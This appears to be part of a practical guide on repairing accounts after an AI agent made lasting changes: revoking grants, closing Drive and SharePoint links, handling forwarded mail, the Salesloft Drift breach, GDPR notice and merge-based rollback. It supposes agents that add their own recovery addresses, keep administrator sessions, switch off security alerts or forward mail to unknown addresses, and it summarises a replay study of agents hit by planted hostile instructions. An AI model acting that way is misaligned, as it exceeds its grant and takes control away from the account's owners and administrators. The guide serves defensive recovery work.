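The administrator should start with the agent's grant and list everything the agent used it to create or change. Any new account, role or key on that list may have been used to make further changes, so the administrator should trace those too, and repeat until a full pass finds nothing new. For example, the agent might have created an account for a contractor, who then approved an application to manage the company's files. Deleting the contractor's account would not necessarily remove the application. The company may have asked for either change, so the administrator should check with the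 contractor's manager before deleting the account or the application.

Deleting a service account's domain-wide delegation entry in Google's console stops the account from acting for the organisation's users. The account can still use any roles it holds in Google Cloud, so the administrator also has to disable its keys or remove those roles. If an outside vendor owns the account, only the vendor can delete the keys, but the organisation can still delete the delegation entry.

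If the agent added its own recovery address to a user's account, whoever controls that address may be able to regain access by resetting the password, even after every password and key has been changed. The administrator should remove unfamiliar recovery details and sign-in methods, such as a passkey on an unknown device, before resetting the password.

An empty search result doesn't rule out changes made while logging was off or restricted. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can turn off audit logging for the whole organisation, and the command `Get-AdminAuditLogConfig` shows whether it is on now. Turning it on again doesn't recover events from the gap. For that period, the administrator has to rely on current settings and on records kept elsewhere, such as notification emails or the agent vendor's run log. Alert rules are also worth checking, because an agent told to reduce unnecessary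 notifications might have switched off a security alert.

### Choosing an administrator account to work from

All these repairs require an administrator's account. If the agent could have changed that account, the repairs may not last. The agent might have added a recovery address, or might still control a browser session where the administrator is signed in. Someone using either could undo the repairs or give the agent a new role.

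The graph shows why this is hard to fix later. If the agent's grant led to control of the administrator's account, every key the administrator issues during the cleanup also descends from that grant, so the company would be replacing suspect credentials with new ones that are also suspect.

The recovery should therefore start from an account that meets all of these conditions:

- It existed before the agent received its grant.
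- The agent never had a role that could reset its password or change its sign-in methods.
- Its password and recovery codes were never in a mailbox, file or browser that the agent could open.
- Its recovery address is outside any mailbox that the agent could read.
- The administrator can sign in to it on a device that the agent never controlled.

Many organisations keep an emergency administrator account for situations like this. It is suitable only if it passes the same tests, and it would fail them if its password were stored in a shared folder that the agent could read. If the agent had a broad role, every other administrator may be ruled out too, even those who never used the agent.

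Emergency controls still require a trustworthy account. In a major incident, GitHub lets enterprise owners block single sign-on for everyone except themselves. That block would not stop an agent that had gained control of an enterprise owner's account.

A group of Vault's unseal key holders can recover without trusting any existing token by together creating a new root token, which has unlimited power. HashiCorp recommends that more than one person watch whenever a root token is in use, and that they revoke it as soon as the work is done. An agent that held a root token could have created others, so the group should also list and check every remaining token.

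If no administrator account in an email or file service qualifies, the company has to ask the provider to restore its control, which usually means proving that it owns its domain. It should first check its account with the domain registrar. If password-reset messages for that account went to a mailbox the agent could read, the agent could have taken control of the domain too.

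## Closing shared links and file permissions

A folder that an agent made public stays public after the owner revokes the agent's grant. In Google Drive, every file and folder has its own list of permissions. When someone opens a file, Drive checks this list, not the grant the agent used to change it. Google's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, names four kinds of recipient for a permission: a user, a group, a domain (everyone in an organisation) and the world.

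OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file services, also attach sharing permissions to the file or folder. As of June 2026, Microsoft describes a sharing link as a revocable secret key to the item. Some links work for anyone, some only for members of the organisation and some only for named people. Each link works until it expires or somebody deletes it.

| Who has access | How to close it in Google Drive | How to close it in OneDrive or SharePoint |
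|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the link | "Share", then set "General access" to "Restricted" | "Manage access", then delete the link |
| Anyone in the organisation with the link | The same | The same |
| A named outsider | "Share", the arrow beside the name, then "Remove access" | "Manage access", then remove the person from the item and from any link |
| People with access to the folder around the file | Change the folder's sharing, or move the file out | Change the folder's sharing, or the site's membership |

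The Google steps come from Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing*, as of June 2026. The Microsoft entries give the usual menu locations.

Publishing a Google Docs, Sheets or Slides file to the web creates a second address that the sharing settings don't control, and by default later edits appear there too. To stop this, the owner opens "File", "Share", "Publish to web" and "Published content & settings", then selects "Stop publishing", according to Google as of August 2026. A published chart also exposes the data behind it, so a graph of salaries by department may reveal individual salaries.

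### Access that comes from a folder

A folder's permissions apply to everything inside it, so an agent can share a file by moving it into a folder that other people can open, without creating a link or inviting anyone. An agent told to tidy up a Drive could easily do this by accident.

Owners could once restrict a single file inside a shared My Drive folder. Google stopped offering this on 22 September 2025 and planned to enforce the same rule for programs from February 2026, according to its *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025). As of April 2026, the Chinese version of Google's sharing guide, *共用檔案、資料夾和雲端硬碟*, still said programs could remove inherited permissions in My Drive. But Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, as of June 2026, says such a request returns an error, and an administrator in the forum thread *Drive Inheritance* reports getting that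 error.

An owner now has two main ways to close one file in a shared folder. One is to move the file to a private folder. The other is to put it in a new subfolder, turn on "Limit access" there and add back the people who need it. The subfolder then lists people under "Access removed", but Google explained in April 2026 that they can still get in through a group or a general link.

If someone removed from a file also has access to the folder that contains it, Google removes or reduces their access to the whole folder, which the owner may not have intended. For example, a supplier removed from one contract might also lose access to every order form shared in the same folder.

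### Finding what the agent shared

Personal accounts have no simple list of everything that is open to the public. ojensen5115, in *Auditing public Google Drive files*, offers scripts that look for such files across an organisation. Any tool of this kind needs its own access to Drive, so using one means another grant to remove afterwards. For a modest number of files, the owner can search by hand:

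1. Use the agent's run log to list the folders and files it created, moved or shared.
2. Check the sharing settings of the outermost folders first, because they affect the most files.
3. Check the listed files one by one, including "Publish to web" for Google's own formats.
4. Open each suspect address in a private browser window without signing in. If the file appears, it is still open to anyone with that address.

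The last test can't detect access granted to named people. In OneDrive, the "Shared" page is a quicker place to start because it lists items the owner has shared.

Searching Drive for `owner:me is:limitedaccess` finds the owner's items that some people with access to the parent folder can't open. The agent may have shut colleagues out this way, but many results will be unrelated to the agent. In April 2026, Google converted older restricted items to this setting and labelled them as limited by Google Drive, according to Google's *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026).

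A Google Workspace administrator can search the Drive log under "Reporting", "Audit and investigation", "Drive log events", with "Visibility" set to "Shared externally". According to Google's *Drive log events*, as of August 2026, the search covers only the last seven days unless the administrator changes the dates. Adding the agent's app ID as a filter limits the results to the agent's actions. The "Prior visibility" field shows whether a file was already public before the agent changed it, in which case it may have readers who depend on it. Some results are false alarms, because Drive marks a file as shared externally if its recipients include a group that allows outside members, even when the group has none.

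The log records events, so it can miss a file that has been shared for years. An administrator in the forum thread *How to audit externally shared files in Drive?* found the log's results inconclusive for this reason. On editions with Google's security investigation tool, an administrator can select files in the results and choose "Audit file permissions", as Amplified Labs' *Drive File Download* shows. Without that tool, a program can list each file's permissions and show whether they come from a folder.

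For OneDrive and SharePoint, the administrator opens "Audit" in the Microsoft Purview portal, selects "Sharing and access request activities" and exports the results. As of May 2026, Microsoft suggests filtering them for four events that cover new invitations, open links and links for specific people, and then showing only guests. These filters can miss two kinds of sharing. When someone shares a file with an outsider who already has a guest account, SharePoint records a `SharingSet` event, which isn't one of the four. An open link names no recipient, so the guest filter may hide it. It is safer to check every sharing event involving a guest, and then separately every `AnonymousLinkCreated` event. A matching `AnonymousLinkRemoved` event, which o365reports lists, shows that someone has since removed an open link.

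### Choosing what to close

The owner should close an open link at once if nobody claims it. If outsiders can edit the file, the owner should remove their access first, because editors in Google Drive can normally change permissions and publish files, so an outside editor could reopen the link. Google warns that people with access can still copy a file in the trash until its owner deletes it permanently, so moving the file there isn't a substitute for these steps.

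Closing a link also shuts out people who were using it legitimately. The owner can avoid interrupting them by giving them access by name before closing it. This works better than issuing a new open link, which they could forward to anyone.

A closed Drive link may also start working again. Its address contains the file's permanent ID, so restricting the file doesn't change the address. If a colleague later sets general access back to "Anyone with the link", everyone who kept the old address can use it again. A deleted OneDrive or SharePoint link stays closed because any new link has a different address, but every legitimate recipient then needs the new one.

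An expiry date is useful when someone needs a file for a known period. On Google work and school accounts, the owner can set one for a named person, up to a year ahead. The Drive API allows expiry dates only on permissions for users and groups, so someone has to close a link that is open to anyone by hand. Organisation links in SharePoint can expire, according to o365reports.

When someone's temporary access to a file expires, they keep any access they have through its folder. My Drive used to work differently: someone with temporary editing rights to a file lost all access to it when those rights expired, even if they could view the folder. In November 2025, in an update reproduced by Devicebase, Google announced that My Drive would change to match shared drives, where folder access continues.

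If the owner decides to keep a permission, the cleanup record should include who needs it, why and until when. Otherwise, the next person to check the folder will have to investigate the permission again.

### One folder and six files

Suppose an agent preparing for an audit shares a Google Drive folder of 240 files through a link that anyone can open. It also lets named outsiders read six files, four in the folder and two elsewhere, so outsiders can open 242 different files.

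Nobody recognises the address that received five of the six files, including all four in the folder. The sixth went to the company's accountant, who needs it until 30 November.

| Step | What it closes | Files outsiders can still open |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's grant | Nothing | 242 |
| Remove the unknown address from five files | One file outside the folder | 241 |
| Set the folder's general access to "Restricted" | The link to all 240 files | 1 |
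| Set the accountant's access to expire on 30 November | Nothing until that date | 1, then 0 |

The second step removes five permissions but closes only one file, because the folder's link still opens the other four. If the company had restricted the link first, 236 files would have closed and all six individually shared files would have stayed open.

The final count is right only if nobody can reach the files another way. If the agent had also moved the folder into a larger one that a contractor can open, the contractor could still read all 240 files after the last step. The company would have to remove the contractor from the larger folder or limit access to the smaller one. A spreadsheet the agent had published to the web would also remain available.

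None of these steps affects a copy the unknown recipient has already made, because it is a separate file in the recipient's own account.

### Files that now belong to someone else

Transferring ownership gives another person control of the file's sharing, so the original owner may no longer be able to turn sharing off. How serious this is depends on the kind of account. According to Google, as of August 2026, work and school accounts can transfer files only within their organisation, and the transfer doesn't require the new owner's acceptance. An administrator can usually reverse such a transfer, and the security investigation tool includes a "Change owner" action.

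With a personal Google account, the recipient has to accept a transfer of file ownership, and the owner can cancel the request until then. But Google makes the recipient an editor as soon as the request goes out. After cancelling, the owner should check whether that access remains and remove it if it does.

Once the recipient accepts the transfer, the original owner becomes an editor and can't cancel it. The new owner can then remove that editor access, so the original owner should copy the file while they still can and ask the new owner to transfer it back. The copy saves the contents, but it has a different address, and other people may still have access to the original. If the agent transferred a folder, the files inside still belong to their previous owners.

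An organisation also loses ownership of a file if it is moved to another organisation's shared drive, even though Google doesn't support direct ownership transfers to outside accounts, according to a Google page from June 2024. Both organisations' Drive logs record the move, so the administrator can find out where the file went and ask for its return. The administrator should also check OneDrive and SharePoint for files moved into a library the company doesn't control.

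### What the records show about a link's use

| How someone opened the file | Google Drive log | Microsoft audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Open link, from outside | Views, edits and downloads by an anonymous user, with no network address | `AnonymousLinkUsed`, without a verified identity |
| Access as a named outsider | The person's email address for views and edits | `FileAccessed`, after the person signs in |

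Microsoft's description of link types says that access through an open link "can't be audited", but its audit guide includes an event for such access. The likely explanation is that the log can show that someone used the link, but not who.

If the company in the example finds 31 anonymous views across 12 of the 240 files, it knows those 12 files were opened, but the views could have come from anywhere from one to 31 people. Some could be from employees, who also appear as anonymous when they aren't signed in. When someone tests a link in a private window, noting the time helps the company tell that test from a stranger's visit later.

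Drive records a preview of a PDF as a download, so a download entry doesn't prove that anyone saved the file. An "Item content prefetched" entry means only that a Google app loaded the file in case the user wanted it next. A "Source Copy" event with the copy type "External" is much stronger evidence, since it shows that someone copied the file outside the organisation.

The other 228 files have no recorded views, but that doesn't prove nobody saw them. Drive doesn't log downloads to a browser's offline cache, for example, and it logs most events only for files whose owners have a supported edition. Views from more than six months ago will also have dropped out of the log. The owner of a personal account usually can't find out whether a stranger used an open link.

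## Dealing with copies that have left the account

Closing a link or deleting a forwarding rule doesn't bring back copies that have already left the account. Unlike the other lasting changes, the owner can't correct a disclosure by changing a setting, because the copy is in a system that someone else controls. A recipient who deletes it may already have read it. The owner can still limit the consequences by replacing any passwords or keys in the copied material, asking for deletion and warning the people it concerns.

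### Working out how much got out

The owner needs three separate lists:

- **What the agent could read.** The scopes in its grant, the user's own rights and the dates of access give the maximum.
- **What the agent did read.** The provider's logs and the agent's run log may show this. For some ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an undated help page, describes activity records that can include each request to a connected app and information about the response. Most agents send what they open to a model on the operator's servers, so the operator has probably received a copy of everything on this list.
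- **What went to anyone else.** This includes forwarded and sent messages, shared files and bulk exports.

A forwarding rule can send out messages that the agent never opened. Suppose an agent creates a rule that forwards 42 messages a day to an address nobody recognises. The owner revokes the agent's grant after 12 days but finds the rule only after 19.

| Period | Messages forwarded | Total so far |
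|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 12, before revocation | 504 | 504 |
| Days 13 to 19, after revocation | 294 | 798 |
| After the owner deletes the rule | 0 | 798 |

Deleting the rule stops further copies from being sent but does not affect the 798 already sent. The owner should check that total against the delivery log, because a mail server may have blocked some of the copies.

The agent may also have read mail that the rule didn't forward. Suppose the mailbox held 18,400 messages when the owner revoked the grant, and the run log shows that the agent opened 1,150 of them, including 90 that the rule also forwarded. The known disclosure is 1,150 + 798 − 90 = 1,858 messages. The maximum is 18,400 + 294 = 18,694, because the rule forwarded 294 messages that arrived after the revocation. If the run log is incomplete, the owner should search the whole mailbox for secrets.

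The number of messages can also understate the loss. A reply often quotes the whole conversation below it, so a message forwarded on the first day may contain text from years earlier. The search should cover quoted text and attachments.

### Passwords and keys in the copied material

Copied data can give someone a new way into the account. For example, if a forwarded email contains a working API key, whoever received the email can use it. The owner should replace exposed secrets before asking anyone to delete the copies.

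*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests searching for words such as "password", "secret" and "key", for the addresses of the organisation's own login pages, and for "AKIA", which appears in the identifiers of long-term Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys. It also recommends TruffleHog, a program that scans for secrets. In a mailbox, it is worth adding "reset", "recovery code" and their equivalents in any other language the owner uses. The search should run on a computer the owner controls, because uploading the messages to an online scanner or another AI agent would create another outside copy.

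| What the search finds | Why it may still matter | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A password | It works on every site where the owner used it | Change it on all of them and sign out other sessions |
| An API key or SSH key | It works without the account's password | Move services to a new key, then delete the old one |
| A password-reset link | Someone may have used it before it expired | Check that account's sign-ins and recovery details, then change its password |
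| Recovery codes | They can replace the second sign-in step and may last for years | Generate a new set and confirm that the old codes no longer work |
| An open link to a file | Anyone with the message can open the file | Restrict the file or delete the link |

Creating a new key doesn't disable the old one. If the old key could do serious damage, the owner should delete it first, even if this stops a service for a while. The owner should also check what anyone did with the old key after the disclosure.

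While the rule was running, anyone who controlled the outside address could have asked another service to reset the owner's password and received the link through the rule. A reset message from those 19 days that the owner didn't request is therefore a warning sign, even if the link has expired.

In the example, suppose the search of the 798 messages finds 11 that contain secrets. Seven contain expired sign-in codes that the owner had requested, three contain passwords and one contains an API key. The owner has to change the passwords and replace the key, which takes perhaps an hour.

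### The Salesloft Drift incident

In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to deal with data that had left their accounts through connections to Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on company websites. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, offered a connection to Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. An intruder stole the credentials for these connections, and the agent itself had not misbehaved.

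Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes the intrusion, drawing on an investigation by the security company Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used these tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen and colleagues, writing for Google, judged that the intruder mainly wanted to collect credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

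On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a timeline showing that its data had already left its account.

| Date | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder entered its Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 17 August | The intruder exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |
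| 20 August | Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare widened its response into a full investigation |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notified the affected customers |

Cloudflare reconstructed the deleted job from the remaining logs. The export contained contact details and the text of support cases, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted keys into their cases while getting help, though Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Its staff built tools to scan the stolen text for strings that looked like Cloudflare secrets. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. Cloudflare reported no suspicious activity involving any of them.

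Cloudflare could replace those tokens itself because it had issued them. It couldn't do the same for a password to another company's service, so it told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised. An owner whose copied mail contains other people's secrets can't replace those secrets either, and has to tell the people affected quickly.

Drift's other connections still needed attention after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Clari/Salesloft handled the OAuth connections centrally but told these customers to revoke the keys themselves at each service. Cloudflare went further and disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them with new secrets.

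The known scope of the incident also grew. Salesloft's first notice said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to access mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who had relied on the first notice would have started responding more than a week late.

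The security company Sophos (2025) had used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, but it still replaced every secret related to Drift and asked the suppliers that handled data for it whether they were affected. In its advisory of 3 September, two of the three suppliers listed had confirmed that they weren't, and one had not yet answered. An agent's owner may face the same wait, since the agent's operator may also pass data to other companies.

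### Asking for copies to be deleted

What the owner can ask for, and how far to trust the answer, depends on who has the copy.

| Who has it | What the owner can ask for | What evidence is available |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown recipient | Nothing directly, though the recipient's email provider may act on a report of abuse | None, so the owner should assume that the copy still exists |
| A known recipient | Deletion of messages and downloads, and the names of anyone who received them next | A written confirmation, which can't prove that no copy remains |
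| The agent's operator | Deletion of conversations, memories, saved files and search indexes | The account's own pages, a data export, a written confirmation and the published retention terms |

A request to a known recipient should identify the messages by date and subject without attaching them again. It should also mention the trash, phones and backups, which people easily forget. A confirmation from the company's accountant, who has a professional duty of confidentiality, is worth more than one from a stranger.

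The operator is usually the easiest holder of copies to deal with, but its copies may be in several places. The owner should export the relevant conversations before deleting them, because they may be the best record of what the agent read. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted ChatGPT conversation.

Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access through that connection but deletes nothing that ChatGPT has already saved. The owner has to check each of these places:

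- **Chats.** Archiving a chat keeps any app data in it. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, removing that data requires deleting the chat.
- **Saved files.** A file in the account's Library or Space survives the deletion of the chat that used it, as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains. Files in projects also need checking.
- **Memories.** ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so the owner should delete both the memory and the chat it came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, whose screenshots date from June 2026, warns that "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source. The memory summary may also leave things out, so its silence about a topic doesn't show that nothing remains.
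- **Workspace indexes.** An administrator can have ChatGPT index a company's Google Drive in advance. This index can remain after an employee disconnects their own account, so only an administrator can deal with it.

The operator may keep some data for a while after the owner has deleted everything. The table combines current help pages with one older Google notice. OpenAI's pages and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers personal Claude plans, show no fixed date.

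| Assistant | Normal deletion | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, personal plans | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | De-identified data for up to 5 years if the user allowed training; flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety scores for up to 7; feedback for 5 years |
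| Gemini | When the user deletes the activity, or automatically after 18 months by default | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to 3 years under the March 2025 terms |

The 18-month default comes from Google's *Gemini*, an undated page. The three-year period comes from a privacy notice last updated on 24 March 2025. In that notice, Google (2025) explains that deleting activity doesn't delete reviewed chats, because they are stored separately from the account. In the notice updated on 5 May, Google (2026) still mentions human reviewers, even for users who have turned off "Keep Activity". An owner whose agent sent sensitive mail to Gemini should check how long Google now keeps reviewed chats.

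Legal exceptions can affect many users at once. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. An organisation can also delay deletion itself. Microsoft stores messages from Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, in the organisation's Exchange mailboxes, so an administrator who places a legal hold on a mailbox to rescue missing mail also suspends permanent deletion of the Copilot messages in it.

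Deleting data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the chat stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. OpenAI says it doesn't train its general models on data that ChatGPT retrieves directly from Google apps. It makes exceptions for text the user pasted in, text that appeared in ChatGPT's answer and conversations the user submitted as feedback. If the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI doesn't train on app data in the conversation.

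Many agents come from smaller vendors that run them on another company's model, so the owner may need to send requests to both companies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for data sent through its API, with exceptions for longer storage that the customer controls, legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. Some companies had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that this option has been unavailable for its Mythos-class models since 9 June 2026 and that Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The owner should ask the vendor which model the agent used on which dates, since an older assurance that nothing was stored may no longer hold.

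### Warning people and notifying a regulator

Replacing a disclosed key compensates for the disclosure because it makes the copied key useless. Some information, such as an employee's date of birth or medical history, can't be replaced, so the only compensation is to help the employee guard against its misuse.

A useful warning covers what information got out and when, who may have it, and what the person should do. Copied mail makes fraud more convincing, because a stranger can refer to a real invoice or colleague. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises calling a colleague directly to check a suspicious email that appears to come from them. The company should give similar advice to customers and suppliers whose correspondence was copied.

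An organisation may also have to notify a regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The definition includes accidents, so an agent's well-meant forwarding rule can count. Disclosing data to the agent's operator under the company's contract and instructions is normally authorised, but disclosure outside them may not be. The regulation does not apply to a private person's purely household activities.

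Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. No notice is required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the organisation notifies the authority after 72 hours, it must give reasons for the delay. A vendor that handles data on the organisation's behalf must tell the organisation about a breach without undue delay.

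The 72 hours run from awareness, which the EDPB takes to mean reasonable certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. They don't run from the day the agent created the rule, or from the end of the investigation. If the company in the example confirms at 09:40 on Monday that the rule sent payslips to an unknown address, it has until 09:40 on Thursday. By then, it may not have read all 798 messages, but Article 33 allows it to send the information in stages. The notice has to cover:

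- what happened, with the approximate numbers of people and records where possible
- a contact who can provide more information
- the likely consequences
- what the organisation has done or plans to do about the breach

Suppose 26 of the forwarded messages contain personal data about 14 people, including their wages. The company doesn't know who received them, so it would be hard to argue that a risk is unlikely, and the company should notify the authority. If the rule had sent them to the company's own accountant, who promptly confirmed deletion, the risk might be low enough for the exception. The company would still have to record the breach, its effects and the response, as Article 33 requires for every breach.

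Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected. The organisation must tell them without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, with a few exceptions, such as when strong encryption makes the data unreadable. As the EDPB did in the hypermarket case, the company in the example should judge the risk to the 14 people by what the messages reveal about them, not by the agent's reason for forwarding the messages.

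In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so an organisation should check which version is in force. Insurance policies, customer contracts and other countries' laws may set their own deadlines, some of which are shorter.

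## Restoring earlier settings without erasing later work

Many of the agent's changes to settings and files are reversible, unlike a disclosure. But people usually keep using the account after the agent has changed it, so restoring everything to its earlier state would also erase their later work.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration brings back the exact earlier state. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect without doing so, such as cancelling a booking and paying the fee.

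Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define the difference formally. An action *a* is reversible if there is another action, *a*⁻¹, that exactly undoes it:

*a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* = no change

The action on the right happens first. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can produce a result the user accepts. Compensation always has some downside, which even a more capable agent can't avoid once it has acted. This follows from the definitions rather than from measurement.

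The equation leaves no room for anything to happen between the action and its inverse. Let *b* be a change that a colleague made after the agent's. The owner wants to keep *b* and lose *a*, which requires

*a*⁻¹ ∘ *b* ∘ *a* = *b*

This is true if *a* and *b* would have given the same result in either order, but it may be false if *b* builds on *a*. Zhai and colleagues describe creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but if a coworker has since written three pages in the file, deleting it destroys those pages.

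### When exact restoration is possible

In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the change.
- The person making the repair already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

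Recovery can fail for any one of three reasons: the earlier state is unknown, the user lacks the authority to restore it, or restoring it doesn't reverse the effects of the change. An audit log may record an edit to a mail rule but not the rule's old contents. If a recipient has accepted ownership of a Google Drive file, the former owner may have a perfect copy but no authority over the original. And if strangers opened a public folder, restoring its sharing settings doesn't undo the disclosure.

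Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, mainly to decide when an agent should ask for approval. An owner can also use the classes to sort repairs. The examples here apply them to an ordinary account.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Listing the mailbox's filters |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private document with a version history |
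| R2, compensable | A known action with a limited cost and an acceptable result | Booking a room that the owner can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access and credentials | Giving a colleague an administrator role |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a customer list to a stranger |

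An action with several effects belongs to the highest class among those effects. Granting an administrator role is R3, even though removing the role may take one click, because its holder may already have used it.

Zhai and colleagues call sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4. The owner should go by what the message contained, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't withdraw a list of salaries.

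### How far to trust an "undo" label

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 15% restorable and 57% irreversible. They drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels do not measure what happened when people tried to undo real mistakes.

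Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of information. For 139 of them, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower.

Agreement was lowest for the R1 (restorable) labels. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools with that label and agreed about only one, rating 15 as R2, ten as R3 and five as R4. Of the 34 R0 tools and 34 R4 tools in the review, 28 and 30 respectively kept their class. There was no independent reviewer, so the results don't establish which set of labels is right. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it, which depend on the account. An owner should therefore check any claim that a tool's changes can be undone.

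A tool's own description is no safer to rely on. MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The hints also cannot express compensation.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where a check based on their classes would have paused the agent. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted hostile instructions, and in 29 of those they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their check would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, their check would have asked for approval 1,904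 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Nobody reran the agents, so the replay can't show whether a pause would have prevented harm.

In the replayed recordings, agents added text to a file 59 times. Only 15 of these cases met the conditions for relying on a saved copy, but the simulation restored the file exactly in all 15.

### What a snapshot erases

The simplest way to restore a file is to save a copy before the agent's edit and put it back afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi compared this with two more careful methods. One restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The other is a three-way merge, which tries to separate the agent's edit from later ones. They tested four versions of a text file and got the same result for all four in each case.

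| What happened after the agent's edit | Put the whole copy back | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

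Leaving the file alone protects the later work but also keeps the agent's edit, so someone still has to repair the file by hand. In a fourth scenario, saving the copy failed and the test system withheld the agent's edit.

Comparing the repaired account with its starting state can miss damage caused by the repair. In one database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also destroyed the new row. After a repair, the owner should check that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's later work remains.

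An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In one test with Git, which stores successive versions of code, a colleague saved a version after the agent did. The command to go back one version removed the colleague's version from the current history and kept the agent's. In another test, Git's undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

Whether unsaved browser drafts could be recovered also depended on the method used. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in rich-text editors. An owner whose agent closed a tab should try the browser's command for reopening it before loading the page again.

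Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to check particular claims and ran them on local test data, making one edit at a time. The cases show how an undo can fail, but not how often it fails in real mail and file accounts or what happens when two people edit at once.

### Merging mail rules

The same problem arises with settings. A mailbox starts with three rules:

- A labels newsletters.
- B moves invoices from a supplier called Northgate to the "Accounts" folder.
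- C flags mail from the owner's manager.

The agent changes B so that the invoices go to "Archive", and adds D, which archives delivery notices. A week later, the owner changes C to cover a second manager and adds E, which flags mail from a new client. In the table, B′ and C′ are the changed versions.

| Before the agent | Just after the agent | Now | After a full rollback | After a three-way merge |
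|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A |
| B | B′ | B′ | B | B |
| C | C | C′ | C | C′ |
| None | D | D | None | None |
| None | None | E | None | E |

The full rollback removes the agent's changes, but the owner loses E and the second manager. The merge keeps both by comparing three versions of each rule:

1. If the rule hasn't changed since the agent finished, use the version from before the agent.
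2. If the agent didn't change the rule, keep the current version.
3. If the agent changed the rule and someone then changed it again, stop and ask.

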